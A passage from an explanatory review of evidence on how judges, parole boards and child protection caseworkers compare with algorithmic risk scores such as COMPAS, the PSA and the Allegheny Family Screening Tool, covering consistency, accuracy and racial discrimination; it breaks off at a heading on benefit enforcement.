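The best-known study of this kind, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined parole hearings in Israel, where two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of rulings at the start of a session. The share fell gradually to nearly zero and returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days (Columbia Business School, *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, 2011).

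Taken literally, this would mean that a prisoner at the end of a session had almost no chance, however good his case. Critics have suggested two less dramatic explanations, both of which assume that the order of cases wasn't random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) argued that prisoners who appeared soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If that explains the pattern, prisoners who appeared late were still at a disadvantage, but because they were less likely to have a lawyer, not because the judge was hungry.

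The other explanation is timing. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. He suggested that judges plan how long each session will last. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end most sessions with refusals, even if she is alert.

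Meier and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, studied the question again using new data from the same setting, covering 2005 to 2008. They found a similar but weaker pattern. It remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer and when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Eleven other recorded characteristics did not vary with a prisoner's place in the queue. They also tested several predictions of the session-length theory and found little support for it.

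These checks make it more likely that judges become stricter as a session goes on, but another result in the paper is a reason for caution. The paper treats a prisoner's place in the queue as effectively random and uses it to estimate how early release affects reoffending. It concludes that each month taken off a sentence lowers the chance of returning to prison by 8 percentage points. Only 42% of prisoners returned overall, so at that rate release five months early would prevent almost all returns. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it suggests that prisoners who appeared early differed from those who appeared late in ways the records don't capture.

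The evidence still shows some tendency for judges to refuse more often later in a session, but nobody has established why. The fall from 65% to nearly zero is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much hunger or tiredness affects judges.

### A parole board measured against risk

*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) compares the New York State Parole Board's decisions with statistical predictions of who would be arrested. Comparing the decisions only with one another would not show whether the whole board was deciding badly, because all its members might make the same mistake. The paper uses the algorithm only to measure the board's performance, and does not propose that the board adopt it.

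Laqueur and Copus trained the algorithm on 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each, such as age, sentence and past arrests. They then applied it to the men the board had refused, and found that their predicted risks were similar to those of the men released. Of the prisoners released in those years, 31% were arrested within three years, and 6.9% were arrested for a violent felony. Laqueur and Copus predict that these figures would have been 35% and 8% if the board had released everyone. The board refused about four in five applications, but by these predictions the prisoners it released were only slightly less likely to be arrested than applicants as a whole.

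The obvious objection is the selective labels problem. Board members interview prisoners and may notice signs of danger that the records leave out. Researchers can sometimes test for this by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did for bail. Laqueur and Copus did not know which board members had decided each case, so they used other tests, including one on 6,784 men whom the board had refused parole but who later left prison when their sentences ended. The algorithm predicted the men's overall arrest rate well but underestimated their arrest rate for violent crimes, predicting 9% when the true figure was 11.7%.

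Another test used data from 2017, when the board released 31% of applicants, up from about 20% in the earlier period. That year's parolees had somewhat more arrests than the algorithm predicted. If the extra people released account for the whole difference, they were about 50% riskier than it estimated. So the board seems to notice something that isn't in the records.

To be safe, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations assuming that the men refused parole were twice as risky as predicted. Even then, the board could have released 49% of applicants in 2015 instead of 20% without raising either arrest rate, or released as many people as it did and roughly halved both rates. It could also have eliminated racial disparities in release while keeping nearly all of these gains.

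This does not prove that the board is bad at judging risk, because it may not have been trying to minimise risk. Only about 1% of the men released after serving time for second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those released after serving time for third-degree burglary. The board may refuse murderers parole because it thinks they deserve more punishment, or because it fears bad publicity if one of them kills again. Since a 2011 change in the law, it has been supposed to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, but it may still consider other things. Laqueur and Copus can't separate poor judgement from retribution. The difference matters less to the prisoner, since a man convicted of murder has good reason to want a decision based on risk alone in either case, though a burglar may not.

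The board was also inconsistent over time. Its release rate more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, although applicants' recorded characteristics barely changed in 2017, when the rise began. Laqueur and Copus mention bad publicity and the governor's appointment of six new commissioners as possible causes. Many prisoners who were refused in 2015 would probably have been released if they had first applied in 2018.

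### Separating discrimination from disparity in bail

New York City's bail judges released 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among defendants in the same courtroom and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. To find out how much of that gap was discrimination, Arnold and colleagues needed to compare Black and White defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

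Comparing Black and White defendants with similar charges and criminal records, the obvious way to test for bias, can hide discrimination. If biased policing has given Black defendants longer records than equally risky White ones, the comparison leaves out any difference in release rates caused by those longer records.

Using the estimates of how all defendants would behave if released can avoid this problem. The table shows the calculation with the study's citywide figures.

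| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Released, then missed court or were rearrested | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| Would stay out of trouble if released (estimate) | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| **Share of these whom judges released** | **86%** | **82%** |
| Would miss court or be rearrested if released (estimate) | 34.6 | 43.6 |
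| **Share of these whom judges released** | **59%** | **53%** |

Judges released White defendants more often both among people who would have stayed out of trouble and among those who would not. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the number of defendants in each group, gives about 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues, who also adjust for courtroom and time, estimate 4.2 points, or 5.4 when they use other methods to extrapolate to a 100% release rate. Holding charges and criminal records constant, the obvious approach, reduced their lower estimate by 0.7 points and so would have hidden that part of the gap.

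The finding does not depend on a precise estimate of risk. For the discrimination to vanish, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to miss court or be rearrested if released, with the estimate for White defendants unchanged. The racial gap in risk would then be nearly twice the study's largest estimate. The study also measures risk partly by arrests. If police were quicker to arrest released Black defendants, it probably overstates their risk and so understates the discrimination.

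Arnold and colleagues find evidence that this discrimination comes both from racial bias, in the form of prejudice or false stereotypes, and from judges using accurate information about group averages to judge individuals. The figures count anyone who could not pay cash bail as detained, so some of the gap may come from judges setting bail that Black defendants were less able to afford.

About 87% of the judges released White defendants more often than equally risky Black ones. The gap tended to be smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and those who saw more Black defendants. Judges who discriminated more in the first half of their cases also tended to discriminate more in the second half.

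The table also shows that judges were much more likely to release people who would stay out of trouble than people who would not, so their decisions tracked risk far better than the parole board's seem to have.

### Names, and the limits of experiments

Discrimination can also occur within a racial group. Researchers asked online participants to rate how stereotypically Black or White the first names of Black male prisoners in Florida were, then compared the ratings with the men's sentences. *Jamal vs James*, the researchers' own summary in Public Health Post, reports that a man named Jamal would serve 409 days longer than a man named James with the same criminal history and equally serious charges. Florida judges must use a standard sentencing score sheet meant to prevent such disparities.

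The name may not account for all 409 days. Parents' choice of names can vary with income and neighbourhood, which might affect a defendant's sentence in other ways, such as through the quality of his lawyer. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in which members of the public sentenced imaginary Black defendants with randomly assigned names. Participants again gave longer sentences to men with more stereotypically Black names, and rated those names as more suggestive of a violent criminal.

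The court records involve real judges, but only the experiment used random names, and its participants were not judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same trade-off in studies that compare human and algorithmic predictions, where experiments make the tasks comparable but simplify the information that a real judge would have.

Researchers such as Rachlinski and Wistrich have also studied judges' biases and mental shortcuts. Legal training does not seem to reliably protect against irrelevant cues, since the Czech lawyers and law students described earlier rated a document lower when it had an AI label. But an imaginary case can only show that a cue can influence people. Measuring how much such cues matter in court requires court records, like those behind the findings on asylum, bail and parole.

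### How large the errors are

Inconsistency between judges ranges from moderate to extreme. A different panel would have decided about 8% of Swiss asylum appeals differently, or up to 27% on the least favourable assumption. In American immigration courts, the typical gap between judges on the same court has exceeded 50 percentage points, and the most extreme pairs have differed by 80 to 90 points. Individual judges are probably inconsistent with themselves too, but there is no trustworthy estimate of how much.

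The best estimates of racial discrimination are smaller. In New York City bail decisions, they range from 4.2 to 5.4 percentage points overall, and from about 1 point for property offences to nearly 11 for violent ones, though the last figure is imprecise. These estimates come from one city more than a decade ago, and other courts may discriminate more or less.

Which judge a defendant gets can therefore matter far more than the defendant's race. But random assignment exposes all groups to the risk of a strict judge, while discrimination repeatedly harms the same group. By the lowest estimate, New York's judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants every year to close the racial gap.

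## Risk scores against judges and parole boards

Judges' errors are a reason to prefer an algorithm only if the algorithm makes fewer. In New York City, researchers built an algorithm that might have prevented up to a quarter of the misconduct by released defendants, mostly missed court dates, without jailing more people than the judges did. In Dane County, Wisconsin, following a risk score that courts actually use would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge.

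### What the scores contain and how well they predict

Most of the scores, like the PSA, are short sums of weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's designers apparently estimated the weights statistically, then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing simpler algorithms, reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Simulations have given conflicting results on whether machine learning would help. Machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while a defendant's file usually contains little more than age, charges, criminal record and perhaps a job.

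Researchers usually report a score's accuracy as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, counting ties as half. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a score that always ranked the first defendant higher would get 1. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For tools used in sentencing, another review found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

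R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* lists the field's conventions, under which an AUC of 0.64 is "good" and 0.71 or higher is "excellent". Those labels are generous. If 18 of every 100 defendants would miss court, a score with an AUC of 0.70 could be used to flag the riskiest 20. Assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width among those who would attend and those who would not, about 7 of the 20 would miss court and 13 would attend. The other 11 who would miss court would not be flagged. The score is much better than chance, since 20 defendants picked at random would include fewer than 4 who would miss court, but most of the people it flags would attend.

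An AUC also doesn't show how high a risk should be before a court jails someone, or whether the predicted outcome occurs in 10% of cases scored at 10% risk. Few validation studies check whether predicted risks match actual rates. Most importantly, an AUC doesn't compare the score's accuracy with a judge's.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. ProPublica's own tables largely support this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants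 were arrested again.

Both sides could be right because Black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate. When base rates differ between groups and flags are about equally reliable for each, false positive rates tend to differ too, as the arithmetic in the opening section shows. Later mathematical work established this but could not determine which standard a court should use.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) write in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a defence of these tools, that the Broward pattern does not appear consistently with other tools in other places. They add that some of those tools predict better for people of colour than for White people, and they call ProPublica's analysis flawed and misleading. The review of 11 studies found that accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, though three studies found lower accuracy for defendants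 of colour. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this literature mostly uses a standard like Northpointe's, which requires people with the same prediction to reoffend at the same rate. Tools that meet this standard could still have unequal false positive rates, so the review does not answer ProPublica's complaint.

Neither side in the dispute over COMPAS compared it with a judge, so the dispute could not show which of the two would treat a Black defendant in Broward County better.

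### Lay people against the scores

Dressel and Farid's study, described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, rather than with judges. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Critics of COMPAS took this as proof that courts were paying for something that untrained people could do almost as well.

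Dressel and Farid, however, told the strangers after each answer whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people were considerably less accurate in later experiments without this feedback. One likely reason is that people learn from feedback how common reoffending is, so those who start out predicting it too often can correct themselves. A bail judge, by contrast, learns outcomes weeks or months later, if at all, and never finds out how the people she jailed would have behaved.

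The experiments also give humans an advantage, because participants usually see only a few relevant facts, in the same format each time. Real judges read police reports and victims' statements, and they see the defendant. Some of this information improves their judgments, and some makes them worse. Researchers have to study real decisions to find out which effect is larger.

### New York's judges against an algorithm

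Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict how defendants would behave if released. Their main obstacle was the selective labels problem, which arose because the algorithm could learn only from defendants whom judges had released. If judges jailed the defendants who seemed dangerous for reasons missing from the records, those defendants would be riskier than released defendants with identical files, and the algorithm would underestimate their risk.

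Judges do know things that the records omit. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, found that judges considered crimes in other counties and time in custody elsewhere, neither of which was in the county's data. They also knew how violent an incident had been, which the researchers' data did not measure. One form described a man who dragged his wife, dropped her so that she hit her head, and punched her again when she stood up.

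Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using judges of differing leniency. Suppose again that a lenient judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. If the algorithm picks the 15 riskiest of the lenient judge's 85 to be jailed too, 70 remain free, as many as the strict judge released from a similar group. Researchers can then use the records to compare how the two groups of 70 behaved, without guessing what a jailed person would have done.

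But this comparison can only test what happens when a lenient judge becomes stricter. For defendants whom every judge would jail but the algorithm would release, the researchers tried several assumptions about risk, including some in which these defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

In the simulations, the algorithm could lower the crime rate by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities, and every category of crime fell, including violent crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure doesn't mean that robberies would fall by a quarter.

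According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, and their release rates hardly fell beyond a certain level of risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges did, but they drew the extra defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of choosing the next most dangerous.

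The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, using the judges' past decisions instead of defendants' conduct. The model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It had learned their general policy, including their mistakes, but applied it the same way every time. This is good evidence that inconsistency accounts for part of the judges' errors, and that an algorithm could improve on a judge's decisions even if it estimated risk no better than the judge.

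The size of the gains depends on assumptions about what the judges wanted. New York's rule that bail judges consider only the risk of missing court limits how far their aims can differ from the algorithm's, and the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who preferred not to jail people with jobs or spouses. But a 2022 draft of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, notes that pooling all the judges also requires assuming that they weigh the two kinds of error the same way as one another, do so for every type of defendant, and have equally good private information. These assumptions are hard to believe given the previous section's evidence on how much judges differ.

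### A test that gives judges the benefit of the doubt

The published version of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) drops those assumptions. Rambachan tests each judge separately and counts her as making systematic mistakes only if no combination of values and private information could justify her decisions.

Suppose a judge's young White defendants include a high-risk group and a low-risk group. The high-risk people she releases miss court 40% of the time. Cases that went to more lenient judges show that the low-risk people she jails would have missed court at most 25% of the time. If she jailed some of the high-risk people and released the same number of low-risk people, fewer hearings would be missed and no more people would be in jail. She may choose to be harsh or lenient towards young White defendants in general, but that choice can't explain why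 she released the riskier ones and jailed the less risky ones.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives detailed results for the city's 25 busiest judges, who heard about 243,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. Between 20% and 32% of them failed the test, depending on which characteristics, such as race, age or a felony charge, the researchers allowed judges to care about for their own sake. These figures are corrected for the false positives that come from testing 25 people at once. Without the correction, about half failed. When misconduct included rearrest as well as missed hearings, at least 64% failed.

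The 20% figure is a minimum, because a judge can pass the test while making many mistakes that some unusual set of values would excuse. It also covers only 25 busy judges. The test still assumes that judges have no further preferences linked to risk. A judge who hated to jail mothers of small children could fail it without misjudging anyone's risk if those mothers often missed court because they had no childcare.

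The judges who failed treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike, but none of the 25 failed when tested only on defendants of medium risk. For at least three-quarters of the judges who failed before the correction, the statistically clearest mistake concerned Black defendants. If the algorithm corrected those mistakes, Black defendants with very low-risk records would benefit most, while some with high-risk records would go to jail instead of being released.

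In Rambachan's 2022 draft, an algorithm that replaced error-prone judges only in extreme cases never did worse than the judges, and sometimes did up to 20% better, on a measure that combines missed hearings with the number of people in jail. Replacing those judges in every case could do up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight unnecessary jailing received. Both figures use the most pessimistic estimates the data allow, so full automation might not do worse in practice, but the case for it is much weaker than Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggest. In middling cases, a judge's extra information may well help more than the algorithm's consistency.

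### A deployed score against a judge

The New York algorithm never decided a real case, but the PSA is in use. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the PSA with a judge, using 1,891 cases from the Dane County trial. The trial tested whether showing the judge the score changed anything, which a later section covers. The researchers could also calculate what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been final.

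They compared the judge's unaided decisions with recommendations that the judge had not seen:

| | PSA recommended no cash bail | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set no cash bail | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of these defendants, and the judge imposed it on 25%. The judge spared 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. The court has their outcomes, which show how many stayed out of trouble and so would have been given bail unnecessarily. The judge also imposed bail on 89 people against the PSA's recommendation. Nobody knows what they would have done without bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst cases. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail orders than the judge made.

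The difference was largest for non-White arrestees. For White people and for women, it was not statistically significant when the outcome was a missed hearing or any new crime. The PSA was harsher without identifying noticeably more of the people who would misbehave. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed offender for missed hearings, and only about a third as bad for violent crime. They tried weights from one-hundredth to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the PSA.

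The result for violent crime is less damning than it looks. Only about 5% of arrestees were accused of a new violent crime, so that measure counts almost any bail order as unnecessary, and whoever orders bail more often will nearly always score worse. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

More importantly, the test doesn't separate the PSA's ability to rank defendants by risk from the strictness of Dane County's table for turning scores into recommendations. The PSA could rank defendants better than the judge does and still lose because the table was strict. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. A county that found its table too harsh could loosen it in an afternoon, far more easily than it could make a judge more lenient.

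In Utah, as the opening section described, recommendations based on the same nine facts were more lenient than the judges' decisions. Virginia's pretrial score may also be more lenient than the state's judges. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates that when the score recommended release for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, judges released the person only 55% of the time. That estimate comes from a statistical model of unobserved outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than the trials. Still, a defendant told that "the algorithm" is harsher or more lenient than a judge would need to know which county the claim is about.

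Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of a different Virginia tool, which identifies low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. If judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature introduced the tool to reduce imprisonment, so by that standard this counts as a success, though a voter who cared mainly about crime might disagree.

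### Parole

The Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole has the only machine-learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find in regular use for this kind of decision. It is a random forest, which sorts each prisoner through many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of past cases, and combines their predictions. The criminologist Richard Berk studied its effects in *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism* (2017). The share of prisoners who got parole did not seem to change when the board began to receive the forecasts. But the board released a somewhat different set of people, and on balance the evidence pointed to fewer rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crime.

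Berk's study compares a board that has forecasts with one that does not, so it cannot show how the forecasts would do alone. Laqueur and Copus's simulation for New York's parole board comes closer to showing this. Its cautious estimate is that arrests would fall by about half at the same release rate. That is a larger gain than Kleinberg and colleagues found for bail, probably because New York's bail judges at least sorted defendants by risk, while its parole board hardly did. Some of the gain may also arise because the board wanted to punish people, rather than because it predicted poorly.

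### What arrest records do to these comparisons

Most of these studies count someone as reoffending if police arrest them. Past arrests, or the convictions that follow from them, also raise a person's risk score. A score can therefore look accurate partly because officers watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, which leads to more arrests there both before and after the score is calculated.

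Uneven policing can also distort an audit in the opposite direction. Suppose a score flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 in each reoffend. Police rearrest all 60 in the heavily policed group but only 30 in the other. Judged by rearrests, the score has made 40 false alarms in the first group and 70 in the second, so it seems biased against the less policed group. A developer who tried to correct this apparent bias would lower the second group's scores, and people in the heavily policed group would then get higher scores than others who were just as likely to reoffend. ProPublica's false positive rates and Northpointe's defence are both vulnerable to this problem because they rely on rearrests.

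*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) counts convictions instead of arrests, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence, so people whom police wrongly arrested do not count as reoffenders. It concedes that this still misses undetected crimes. Using convictions also doesn't fix the example above, in which everyone arrested was guilty, because people whom police never catch cannot be convicted. The main New York results are more trustworthy than most because they concern missed hearings, which depend less on policing, although the algorithm's inputs still include criminal records.

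None of this automatically favours judges. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that a judge reads the same records, usually for a few minutes, and may be misled in the same way. With a points table, anyone can see how much each prior conviction counts and argue for a lower number. Their article grew out of an open letter against abolishing the tools, so it is advocacy, but on this point it is right. Biased records undermine the claim that a score is fair in itself, but a score could still be fairer than a judge unless the judge discounts those records. Arnold and colleagues' findings give little reason to think that New York's judges did.

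### Which algorithms beat which humans

| Algorithm | Humans | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Lay people who got feedback | Correct predictions of reoffending | Nearly equal |
| COMPAS and similar models | Lay people without feedback | Correct predictions of reoffending | Algorithm usually better |
| Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm | New York City judges | Misconduct, mainly missed hearings, at the same jailing rate | Algorithm better by up to 24.7% |
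| Rambachan's algorithm, extreme cases only | New York City judges who made systematic mistakes | Missed hearings and jailing combined | Algorithm at least as good |
| PSA with Dane County's table | Dane County judge | Unnecessary cash bail | Judge better |
| Laqueur and Copus's algorithm | New York State Parole Board | Arrests at the same release rate | Algorithm better by about half |

The algorithms that most clearly outperform officials are ones that researchers built to study those officials, using large sets of local records and a cutoff matched to the officials' own release rate. The scores that courts have bought or adopted are cruder, and their cutoffs reflect local policy. No court was offering Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, though a New York defendant with a very safe record would have had good reason to prefer it to a judge.

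## Caseworkers and the systems that advise or replace them

In child protection, caseworkers who can consult a risk score seem to protect children somewhat better than those who can't, and the score probably narrows racial gaps in whom they investigate. In benefit fraud, most agencies never measured how fairly their staff chose whom to check, so nobody can say whether the software that took over was fairer. Amsterdam measured this, and its algorithm ended up no better than the staff, despite being designed with unusual care.

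### Discrimination by child protection workers

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to an American child protection agency, a screener decides whether to open an investigation. If the screener opens one, an investigator visits the family and may place the child in foster care. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, studied both decisions in more than 200,000 allegations from Michigan between 2008 and 2019. They could adapt the method that Arnold and colleagues used for New York's bail judges because chance largely determined which screener and investigator handled a case. They compared Black and White children who were equally likely to face another investigation within six months if they stayed at home.

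Screeners opened investigations 5 percentage points (8%) more often for Black children than for White children at the same risk. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 percentage points (50%) more often. Overall, a report about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care, and investigators accounted for at least four-fifths of that gap. Investigators evidently discriminated despite having more time and information than screeners. They see nearly everything the screener saw and have up to 30 days to decide, while a hotline call lasts about 15 minutes.

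It is harder to say whom the discrimination harms. The gap was concentrated among children who would have faced further maltreatment at home. Reports about these children led to foster care in 8.5% of cases if the child was Black and 4.5% if the child was White. Among children who would have been safe at home, the gap was small and could be due to chance. Earlier research in Michigan found that at-risk children of both races did better in foster care, so leniency towards White parents may be harming their children. Most investigators were White, and investigators were less likely to remove at-risk children of their own race. Black parents and White children in dangerous homes therefore both have reason to want a different decision-maker.

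Like the New York bail study, this one may understate the discrimination. Its measure of risk counts new investigations, and teachers and screeners may act more quickly on worries about Black families.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Few screeners work without any aid. About two-thirds of American states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a standard form on which workers record risk factors by hand (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, left screeners to their own judgement until August 2016, when it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

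*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool works. It draws on county records about everyone named in a report, including parents and other members of the household. The records cover earlier reports to child protection, court cases, time in jail, other county services and the child's birth, but the tool does not use race. It estimates the chance that a court would order each child's removal from home within two years if the county investigated. It converts this chance into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

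If that score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to. If every score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends against investigating, but screeners can still order an investigation without anyone's approval. In all other cases, screeners see the score and decide for themselves. Investigators never see it. The tool isn't used when a report alleges abuse as state law defines it, because the county must investigate those reports.

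The tool predicts removal, a decision officials make, because the county has no direct record of maltreatment. If investigators in Allegheny discriminate as those in Michigan did, the tool may predict more removals of Black children than their circumstances justify. The tool also relies on public records, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that this might count against families who have asked the government for help. A richer family with the same problems might have used private services, which don't appear in the county's records.

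### Whether the tool narrowed the racial gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared nearly 80,000 reports from before and after the county adopted the tool. Before adoption, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half, although that estimate is less certain.

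A research team that included Stapleton and Cheng had reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the tool was more racially unequal than the workers, who corrected it. After the county sent the team better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations. The table shows the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated, in the revised analysis.

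| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with workers who don't, while Stapleton and colleagues focus on what would happen without the workers. Both can be right if the tool improves workers' decisions but would do badly alone.

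They do disagree about how much the tool helped. In the table, the gap barely changed when the tool arrived, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it shrank by almost a third. They counted reports instead of children and covered more years, which may explain some of the difference. Stapleton and colleagues also put little weight on their before-and-after figures, because other things could have changed at the same time. In the data the county first gave them, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9.0. The tool probably narrowed the gap, but by an uncertain amount.

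The simulation of the tool alone is also less damaging to the tool than it looks, because it assumes that the county would investigate every child rated as high risk. That is 58% of all children, well above the share that workers chose. A stricter cutoff would have produced fewer investigations and perhaps a smaller gap. As with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, the result depends on both the quality of the score and the chosen cutoff. It is even less clear whether the tool is more accurate than the workers. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the corrected one, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

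The gap shrank most among families with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate. It fell by 6 points there, about 65% of the earlier difference, and that improvement lasted, although the overall gap widened again over time. The county also began investigating more of these high-scoring families, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the county caught White families whom screeners used to let through. It also became rarer for a child to enter foster care within six months after the county declined to investigate, by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. Given the Michigan findings, this is probably an improvement for White children, but it offers less to a Black family hoping for fewer investigations.

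The tool also seems to have made screeners more alike. Among the 29 screeners with enough cases to compare, several had large racial gaps before the tool arrived, and the gaps varied less between screeners afterwards. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool and have an interest in its success, so independent replication would be valuable.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

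*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a trial of a similar score in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial randomly assigned whether the team could see a family's score, and the family kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

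The researchers judged the results by hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment all fell, and the improvement in an index combining them was just significant. For some children the score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up, and these children did no better than the control group, as we would expect if the score made the difference.

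Workers achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. The score is a summary of a family's history rather than an instruction, and it contains nothing about what the caller has just reported. A child with no history may need an urgent visit because of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, while a report about a family with a long history may not concern abuse or neglect at all. The teams' notes suggest that having the history in one number let them focus more on the new allegation and on changes in the family's circumstances.

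The findings on race are striking but uncertain. Among children with below-average scores, teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. When teams could see the score, the difference nearly disappeared. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Harm also fell more among Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than among others, but those differences could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of an error in how the statistical software combined the results.

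The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, since that would have been illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. Their simulations suggest that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, and that the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. This supports the Allegheny finding that workers soften the tool's effects on disadvantaged groups, although simulations are weaker evidence than the trial.

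Other counties may not get the same benefit. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a western American county where a technical fault let teams see a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. They treated high-risk families no differently, and the effects faded over time. The paper also cites a study of 121 counties (Eiermann, 2024), in which tools used later in the process seemed to narrow racial gaps but may have increased interventions in poor families.

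### Three failures in benefit enforcement

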